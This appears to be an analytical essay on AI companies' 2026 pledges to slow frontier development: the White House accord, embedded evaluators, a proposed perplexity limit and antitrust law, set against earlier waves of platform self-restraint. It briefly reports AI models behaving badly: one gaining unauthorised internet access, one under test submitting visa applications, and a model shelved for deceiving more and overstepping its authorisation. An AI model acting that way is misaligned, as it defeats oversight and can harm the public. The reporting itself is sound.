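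### Nine hours on 12 September

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he endorsed | What he bound his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower growth in capabilities, by a plan in three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay: "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, within four days |
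| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction, with details still to work through | Nothing |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Imitation is unusually easy to see here because all three replies named Amodei or his essay. Musk's was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's calls for a slowdown since signing the 2023 letter. But a short post on a social network requires almost nothing of its author, and the replies spread an opinion in those nine hours. The only restraint offered that day was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic took another 33 days to put in place and OpenAI about two months.

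Anthropic promised that day to let others check, but not to slow down by itself, which would have been a much bigger commitment.

Altman also said, in an interview released that Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This looks more like a sacrifice, but the company had not given up much money, since by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private company can also develop models as fast as a public one.

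The day's announcements did suit companies that feared Congress. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The statements came while lawmakers were deciding whether to stay in Washington, when the threat of regulation should have its greatest effect.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that outsiders should confirm that companies take enough time over safety. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because that year's models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways and researchers would not have known how to use the time. He argued that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment fails, so an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

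The first step is to place evaluators inside the companies, with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. This addresses the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator who sees training as it happens shortens the delay before competitors learn of cheating, provided the evaluator is free to tell them.

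In the second step, the leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some of this was legally difficult and would need the government's support.

The third step is global, and he ranked three possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on models that improve themselves would be the hardest. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent.

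Amodei said openly that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese developers who had not slowed would pull ahead. If the lead is nine months, American companies could delay by a total of nine months under the second step. After that, they would need the third step or would have to speed up again.

Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, because milder versions had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. This resembles the shared-reputation argument, but his worry was that everyone's models might have the same fault, not that the public would blame everyone. He also warned that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and the incident does not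 show how likely it is.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella were at the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

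The accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, who had not joined the calls of 12 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that he talked to Speaker Johnson while seated with him at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Johnson, whom legislators were begging to act on AI, therefore had a hand in the origin of a pledge that made acting less urgent. Video game companies did much the same in 1994 when they took their ratings plan to Congress.

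Each company agreed to four layers of control. At first they had no dates, and the companies added those only in December.

| Layer | What each company undertook | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they stay aligned | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To have staff who monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
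| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors review the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of the layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". They also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but it has no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means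 of enforcement.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called the commitment only a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

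An external auditor is also a weaker check than an embedded evaluator. The auditor tests whether a company's own controls work as intended, and the company chooses both the controls and the auditor. An evaluator with an employee's access may find problems that those controls don't cover.

The accord has produced more than signatures. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in mid-October. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is now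 director of national intelligence and ran the SEC during the cryptocurrency advertising bans of 2018.

The White House published the December dates on the 3rd, 65 days after the signing. The dates are still voluntary, and none of them sets a deadline for an auditor to finish its work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet every deadline in the table by hiring people and holding one meeting. The dates still go further than the White House commitments of 2023, because anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor.

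### What the companies delivered by early December

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | An 11-day halt |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | One release lost; a successor came out in November |
| 29 September | Six companies | Signed the accord | None |
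| 15 October | Anthropic | Gave six METR staff employee-like access | None directly |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Announced four embedded assessors | None directly |
| November | Anthropic | Amodei's second essay, with principles for a law | None yet |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed that companies agree on capability limits | None yet |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Answered with its own figures and objections | None yet |

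OpenAI's halt began eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, but the cause was another failure. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI (2026) explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had already paused some training in August, before anyone called for a common slowdown. It seems fairest to count both pauses as repairs after accidents. Altman counted them as pacing, which he told CNBC on 29 September included "sometimes not training a model".

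The changes OpenAI made after the 11-day halt may matter more than the halt itself. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which is what pacing would look like from outside, though only the company can say by how much.

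OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving something up. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, who runs safety there. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived more and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No rival could follow because none had a similar model to withdraw. The sacrifice was real but short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

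### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI has a looser arrangement with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

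On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it might speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, but such redactions leave a large gap in a system meant to let rivals verify one another, since the best evidence of how fast a company is moving may often help its competitors move faster.

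METR nevertheless criticized its host, concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had seen in current ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether METR prompted the admission, but one would hope for this order of events when an evaluator finds a problem.

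### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from what companies should do to what a law should contain. He listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken several voluntary steps towards these and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

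The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI risk, agreed with much of the legislative plan but doubted Amodei's premise that good choices by careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. On this view, if Anthropic's best practice is inadequate, getting rivals to copy it does not help enough to justify speeding up the field by competing at the frontier.

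### A limit needs a ruler

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

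Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word in a passage. A model that consistently gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. The test is attractive because anyone can run it on any model with the same text and get a single number. An agreement to "slow down" has no such measure, so a firm can't be caught breaking it.

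Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could game it by, for example, keeping text like that in the test out of its training data, which would make its model look further from the limit than it was. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it good at tasks. The second stage can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, while hardly changing how well it predicts the next word, so a limit on perplexity would restrain only the first stage.

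This is a real disagreement about measurement, and both sides argued it quickly and in public. Twelve weeks after four leaders agreed that AI should advance more slowly, two of their companies were still discussing what "more slowly" meant.

### Whether anything slowed down

METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) then reported how well the company's successive models predicted unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

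The figures rule out a slowdown large enough to cancel the speed-up, but the September calls may still have had some effect. Both trends began well before September, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone without the calls. The figures also fit Amodei's case for pacing, since he had given this acceleration as one of his two reasons.

Companies kept releasing new models after the calls of 12 September. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Google's Gemini 4 models were on sale that month. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. Companies had probably begun training several of these models before the calls, so the releases are weak evidence of bad faith. Models that companies start training in 2027 will be better evidence of whether the pledges changed anything.

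Meta accepted audits but said little about speed. Its chief scientist had signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg was absent from the list on 12 September and then drafted an accord that left speed out. In terms of the two-firm example, Meta was a holdout on pacing and a leader on auditing. It had a commercial reason to hold out, since limiting everyone to the same slower pace would tend to keep a trailing company behind. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave 44 to Meta's Muse Wonder on its index of model ability, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, and 65 to Claude Fable 5.2, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

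Chinese developers made no such statements, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made its weights public in November, and Alibaba also launched a new flagship model. Moonshot did limit its model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

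The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, the only part of Amodei's third step that anyone has begun. Trump was reluctant to go further, asking why he would want to do anything while the United States was ahead.

### Could rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after the calls, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement that harmed paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

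The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers must first prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that rivals agreed to act alike, not just that they did so. Four executives publicly praising one essay is parallel conduct, and each had an obvious reason to speak without consulting the others. The subscribers have an advantage that X lacked in its case against the advertisers, because they buy the product whose improvement the companies allegedly held back. But they would still have to show that it was held back. The companies' best defence is the evidence that AI sped up in 2026, though it would be an odd argument for them to make.

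A real agreement to limit the pace would put the companies at much greater legal risk. Courts treat the most blatant agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever the justification. For other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

Even in that fuller inquiry, courts give safety less weight than a newcomer might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that the inquiry concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that a claim that competition itself is harmful belongs before Congress. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists who had jointly refused to send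 X-rays to insurers said they were protecting patients' care, and they also lost. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing to build better models is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

Joint safety standards carry less antitrust risk than agreements to limit training. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards body's meeting with their supporters to keep out plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. But the Court also recognised that private standards can help competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested firms from biasing them. Companies could probably agree on a common test for dangerous abilities with modest legal risk. An agreement that nobody will train a model beyond a given perplexity before a given date, however, is a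 limit on output, whatever its purpose.

The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that rivals may lawfully join in asking the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. That ruling protects the July statement and Amodei's call for legislation. But officials' tacit approval does not protect a private pact, as the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case against oil companies. If the companies added a limit on the speed of AI development to the accord, Trump's signature would not in itself make that limit lawful.

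Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. They were mostly talking about different things. A company can admit evaluators, run tests or shelve a model by itself without a waiver. Amodei's second step requires companies to agree with one another on limits, which creates the antitrust risk. On 30 November OpenAI proposed such an agreement, the kind of step for which Amodei had said companies needed the government's help.

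Most of the antitrust specialists whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption and favoured guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker than an exemption, but courts need not follow it. The Department of Justice can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

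Holding the whole discussion in blog posts does not remove the legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a public call with analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Only the commission can bring that kind of case, so the subscribers could not sue on that basis. An evaluator that works inside several companies, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI, raises a related risk, because if it passed one company's plans to another, it could look like the hub of an agreement. These legal risks add to the commercial pressure to redact.

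### Regulatory capture, or an election tactic?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. On the night of 12 September, Berkowitz reported, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown would turn out to be "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Trent argued that slowing the "frontier" protects the companies already there from competitors, and that talk of catastrophe is Anthropic's marketing.

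This is partly right. Anthropic was ahead, and a slowdown tends to preserve existing rankings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was also preparing to sell shares on the basis of a market it estimated at $30 trillion. Auditors and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they are a heavier burden for a small rival than for a large one.

Karpf's own objection was that the industry should not police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and he was willing to grant that the concern was genuine. One can accept his argument and still think the companies sincere. The accord gives his argument some support, since the companies drafted it themselves.

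Amodei's November essay is the best reply to the charge of regulatory capture. A company seeking capture would normally want federal rules to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who does not admire Anthropic's strategy, strongly agreed with both positions.

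The charge that the call was an election tactic now looks weaker, because both companies made their most specific proposals after the 3 November election. The timing suggests that they wanted to influence lawmakers rather than the election, since a new Congress takes office in January and may well legislate.

OpenAI met part of Sacks's dare by halting its training and shelving a model without waiting for anyone. Neither company has met the other part, which was to commit to a slower pace that an outsider could check. Sacks seems to have stopped asking for that commitment, since seventeen days after the dare he praised an accord that set no pace.

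## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The calls of September 2026 spread faster than any earlier restraint but committed the companies to less. Comparing all seven cases can show whether faster restraint is usually weaker. The cases contain nine waves of restraint, because two of them cover two episodes each. The comparison should also include two failures. No laboratory paused after the 2023 letter, and in January 2026 X limited Grok only in stages, while governments were blocking it or opening investigations.

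Several entries in the table are judgements. Cost is judged by comparing the income a company gave up with its total income at the time. The threat of regulation is rated strong where officials had aimed an inquiry, a bill or a formal demand at the companies themselves, moderate where officials had taken an interest but gone no further, and weak otherwise. Where the trigger is unclear, the count starts at the first company's announcement.

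| Case | Trigger | Days from trigger to last mover | First mover | Did a rule exist? | Cost to the firm | Could outsiders see compliance? | Threat of regulation | Holdouts | Rule and enforcement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images, 2015 | Theft of celebrities' photographs | About 330 | Reddit | At Facebook | Almost none | Partly | Moderate | None known | Rule kept; removal on request now US law |
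| Deepfakes, 2018 | Motherboard's second report | 14 | Discord | Yes, but unclear at Reddit | Almost none | Yes | Weak | None known | Rule kept, enforcement weak |
| Cryptocurrency ads, 2018 | Unclear | 104, from Facebook's ban | Facebook | No | Small | Yes | Strong | None known | Licence checks replaced the ban; scams get through |
| Infowars, 2018 | CNN's question to Facebook | 57 | Apple | Yes | Small, plus political attacks | Yes | Weak | Twitter, for 32 days | Kept at YouTube, reversed at X |
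| Facial recognition, 2020 | Killing of George Floyd | 17 | IBM | No | Almost none at the time | Only the terms | Moderate | NEC, Idemia, Clearview AI | Kept in Amazon's and Microsoft's terms, hard to check; IBM partly back |
| Trump, 2021 | Attack on the Capitol | 6 | Twitter and Facebook | Yes | Some audience, plus political attacks | Yes | Weak | None of any size | Reversed by March 2023 |
| Frontier safety frameworks, 2023–24 | White House commitments | About 300, to the third company | Anthropic | No | Low until a model nears a threshold | Only the text | Moderate | Mistral, Z.ai | Promises to pause weakened or dropped; some duties now law |
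| Chatbots and minors, 2025 | Reuters report on Meta | 76 | OpenAI promised first, Meta acted first | Partly | Under a tenth of declared users at Character.AI | Partly | Strong | xAI | Rules kept, age checks leaky |
| Call to slow AI, 2026 | Unclear | Under 1, from Amodei's essay | Anthropic | No | None for the words, high for slowing | Hardly | Strong | Meta on speed, Chinese developers | No agreed limit; evaluators inside two companies |
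| *Failure:* letter for a pause, 2023 | Release of GPT-4 | Never | Nobody | No | High | No | Weak | Every leading laboratory | Nothing to enforce |
| *Failure:* Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images on X | No wave | X, under pressure | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Strong | X itself | Limits leaky; EU ban since 2 December |

The trigger column is the least reliable, because whoever picks the trigger already knows what happened next. For example, if the count starts at Motherboard's first report on deepfakes, the deepfake wave took 58 days and no longer looks fast.

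### What the fast waves share

Four waves were fast. In the deepfake, Trump and facial recognition waves, the last company acted within three weeks of the trigger, and in September 2026 four leaders spoke within nine hours. In all four, the companies gave up little income. Deepfakes earned the platforms almost nothing, police customers paid Amazon very little, and the leaders lost no income by praising an essay. The Trump wave fits this pattern least well because he drew an enormous audience, though Twitter's shares soon recovered.

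The income a firm gives up is a fairer measure of what a ban costs, because it can be estimated without knowing what the firm decided. If a ban counted as cheap whenever the scandal would have cost the firm more, every ban that happened would count as cheap, and this finding would be true by definition.

Firms don't always act quickly, even when restraint requires them to give up little. The companies that acted against stolen nude photographs in 2015 also gave up almost nothing, but the last of them took about eleven months. Part of the delay came from Google, which objected on principle to editing its search results.

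Restraint would have required firms to give up more in the two failed cases than in the successful ones. A laboratory that paused for six months in 2023 would have given its rivals the lead. The Grok case is more informative because almost every other condition that might produce quick restraint was present. An existing rule, visible breaches, heavy press coverage and official threats together did not make X act quickly against a tool that was helping it sell subscriptions.

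The fast waves also differ on these conditions. The deepfake and Trump waves both extended or enforced rules that companies already had, and anyone could check whether the account or forum was gone. The facial recognition wave had neither advantage, yet three companies announced limits in three days. Firms gave up little in every fast wave, but only half of the waves extended an existing rule and were easy to see. So it is only partly right that restraint spreads fastest when all three conditions hold.

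In the fast waves where companies had no existing rule to enforce, they announced restrictions first and made them binding later. Amazon updated its terms 16 days after its announcement on police use, and Anthropic took 33 days to put evaluators in place. It seems a company can enforce an existing rule, or announce one it hasn't written yet, within a few days. Writing a new rule and putting it into effect usually takes weeks.

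In the fast waves, visibility probably helped by letting outsiders see which firms had joined and put pressure on those that had not, as reporters did over deepfakes and campaigners did with Microsoft. In the two-firm example, I would expect it to help by letting each firm see whether its rival is cheating. The fast waves didn't need that kind of checking. For example, nobody needed to know how many police searches Amazon was still processing.

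Campaigners and employees had also prepared some of the fast waves in advance. The ACLU had been pressing Amazon for two years before Floyd's death. Two months before the September calls, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. A company whose rivals have publicly admitted the problem has less reason to fear looking foolish if it speaks first. Counting from trigger to last mover leaves out this preparation and makes some waves look more sudden than they were.

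### The three explanations

If firms imitate one another, we would expect a long wait followed by a burst of action. The Infowars and facial recognition waves seem to fit this pattern. The deepfake wave, which a small chat service started, fits less well.

If firms copy each other's restraint, they should also copy each other's reversals. Google readmitted some cryptocurrency exchanges less than four months after Facebook did, and Meta and YouTube let Trump back after Twitter had. But IBM returned to face matching for a government in 2023, and three years later neither Amazon nor Microsoft had dropped its police limit. A firm has reason to copy a reversal only if it would gain from it, and the police market had offered Amazon and Microsoft very little.

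The threat of regulation was strong in three of the nine waves, and two of those three were among the slower ones, at 104 and 76 days. Firms are reluctant to restrict what earns them money, and officials press hardest where firms are reluctant. The pressure and the delay therefore probably have the same cause, so these cases don't show that pressure slows companies down. The threat explains the dates of particular announcements better than it explains how fast a wave moved. For example, companies announced chatbot limits just before a Senate hearing and just after a new bill.

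The facial recognition case contradicts the further prediction that restraint would weaken when the threat faded. Amazon and Microsoft kept their limits after Congress abandoned the police reform bill in 2021.

X's behaviour shows that the threat of regulation can fail to produce restraint even after it has become law. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item". The case that the European Commission opened in January 2026 was still unresolved in December. A company has little reason to limit itself first if it doubts that a regulator will punish it soon.

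The threat behind the September calls was also less certain than it looked. Two days after the calls, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world could not agree on how to balance safety with innovation. Companies may fear a law that is unlikely to pass if it would be severe enough, as a ban on the most advanced AI would be. But the uncertainty also gives them a reason to make only statements at first and see whether those satisfy Congress.

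Shared reputation is the weakest explanation of the timing. It predicts a joint code within days, and none of the waves produced one. In 2025, most AI companies that had not yet faced lawsuits involving children changed little, and rival chatbot makers kept quiet during the Grok scandal. Shared reputation better explains why Amodei urged every frontier company to treat the Hugging Face incident as its own, but the accord that followed set no limit on speed.

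I think a scandal or an accident usually prompts the first company to act, and how quickly other companies adopt restraint that requires little sacrifice then depends on imitation. Restraint that requires a large sacrifice also seems to need officials' involvement, and even then it comes late and is incomplete.

### How platforms copy each other's rules

*The Rise of Content Cartels*, by the legal scholar evelyn douek (2020), gives the fullest account of platforms acting in concert. It describes other platforms falling "like dominoes" after Apple removed Jones's podcasts, and finds the same pattern in the bans on intimate images and in web hosts' rush to avoid the forum 8chan after the internet company Cloudflare dropped it. Several companies are unlikely to have finished weighing free speech against harm in the same week by coincidence. Douek, like Karpf, thinks companies act together to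 share the criticism, and adds that small platforms can shelter behind large ones.

A rival's refusal can also encourage restraint. Facebook drew sustained criticism for leaving up a video doctored to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, look drunk, while YouTube won public credit for removing it. Twitter was in a similar position to Facebook in August 2018, when it was the last large network to keep Alex Jones. A holdout therefore takes in some of the users and money that other firms give up, but it also makes those firms look better.

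Douek writes more broadly about what happens when platforms formalise their cooperation, and calls an arrangement a content cartel if platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. These are not cartels in the antitrust sense, since the companies advertise them. Cooperation began with child sexual abuse images. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a known image into a digital fingerprint so that a platform can block copies of it. Facebook adopted it in 2010 and Twitter in 2011, but Google took until 2016, even though the images were illegal everywhere that mattered to these companies and nobody defended them.

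The companies hesitated to do the same for terrorist material because governments disagree about who is a terrorist, but by the end of 2016 they had announced a shared database of digital fingerprints. EU legislators had threatened to act if the companies did not adopt "voluntary" measures, and that pressure led to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the industry body that runs the database. As with video game ratings, the threat of regulation produced a joint institution, this time in roughly a year.

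Outsiders cannot inspect the database or learn which company added an item. If one company wrongly adds a news photograph, many services may remove it, and its owner will struggle to find out whom to contact. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, the members announced that they had added more than 800 fingerprints, a figure outsiders could not check. Small platforms that lack the staff to review each match in effect accept the large platforms' judgement. When many services remove the same item, the public may also think that each decided independently.

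That last objection applies equally when companies never speak to each other. If Dylan Byers's sources were right about that weekend in August 2018, two Apple executives strongly influenced whether Jones could use three other large services, and none of the four companies had to defend the combined result.

Cooperation also has advantages. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one young man in Poland, became popular with supporters of Islamic State. He couldn't read Arabic posts and considered removing them all, but access to the shared database let him find the propaganda without doing so. Douek concludes that platforms should cooperate, with oversight from independent experts, where material is illegal, fairly easy to define and hard to detect without shared tools. Where speech is lawful and people disagree about it, each platform should write and defend its own rule. By this test, the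 industry should work together against intimate images, and the decisions on Jones and Trump should have been separate in substance as well as in form.

Douek also argues that companies keep their compliance hidden partly because disclosure can draw criticism. When several of them removed accounts linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong, only Twitter published its data. Researchers then found innocent accounts in Twitter's list, and Twitter took most of the criticism. An AI company deciding how much an embedded evaluator may publish has a similar incentive to limit disclosure.

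Comparisons of platforms' written rules seem to indicate less copying between companies than the famous episodes suggest. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) found that the substance of the rules varied significantly between platforms, though they were more alike on some subjects, especially those on which society already agreed. Schaffner and Bhagoji (2024) point out that American law mostly leaves content moderation to the companies, so their policies can diverge and a single platform may apply its own inconsistently. They contrast this with copyright, where the law is well established. Perhaps five companies adopted similar rules on intimate images in 2015 because so few people were willing to argue against them.

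Over longer periods the rules do grow in the same direction. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, traced the hate speech policies of eight platforms back to their founding and found that they had expanded to cover much more content and many more protected groups. *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time* (Dubois and Reepschlager, 2024) compares Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2005 to 2020. At first the companies made users responsible for dealing with abuse, and later they also gave responsibility to the platform itself, its software and outside groups. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that Twitter's rules grew from 567 words to 19,131. The growth came in waves and sped up from the second half of 2017, when public and political pressure was rising.

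Platforms that lengthen their rules in the same year may be responding to the same election or attack rather than imitating each other. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, holds that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter tend to influence what other platforms do. This is plausible, though the smaller companies Discord and Reddit led two of the nine waves.

Chan (2025) looked for influence between AI companies and social networks by tracking the vocabulary of their policies from 2022 to 2024. The language on privacy and accountability converged with OpenAI's, while the language on user choice and the platforms' own power diverged. Chan attributes significant influence to OpenAI. Time-series methods can show that one company's wording changed before another's, but new privacy laws or lawyers moving between firms could produce the same sequence. Companies can also share vocabulary while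 enforcing different limits.

On Reddit, volunteers write the rules of each community. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) follows how those rules spread between communities from 2011 to 2023. Its hypothesis was that interventions by Reddit itself would speed up copying. In one period communities did hurry to write formal rulebooks, but when Reddit enforced a particular rule directly, communities copied that rule from each other less. Unlike competing companies, these volunteers have no sales to lose, but something similar may happen when a legislature turns a voluntary ban into law. Once every platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours, no company needs a rival's example, and imitation will matter mainly for restraints the law doesn't require.

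### What became of the restraints

Lawmakers have gone furthest with intimate images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the 48-hour takedown duty took effect (Newsroom America). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain if a platform misses the deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies in Britain that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

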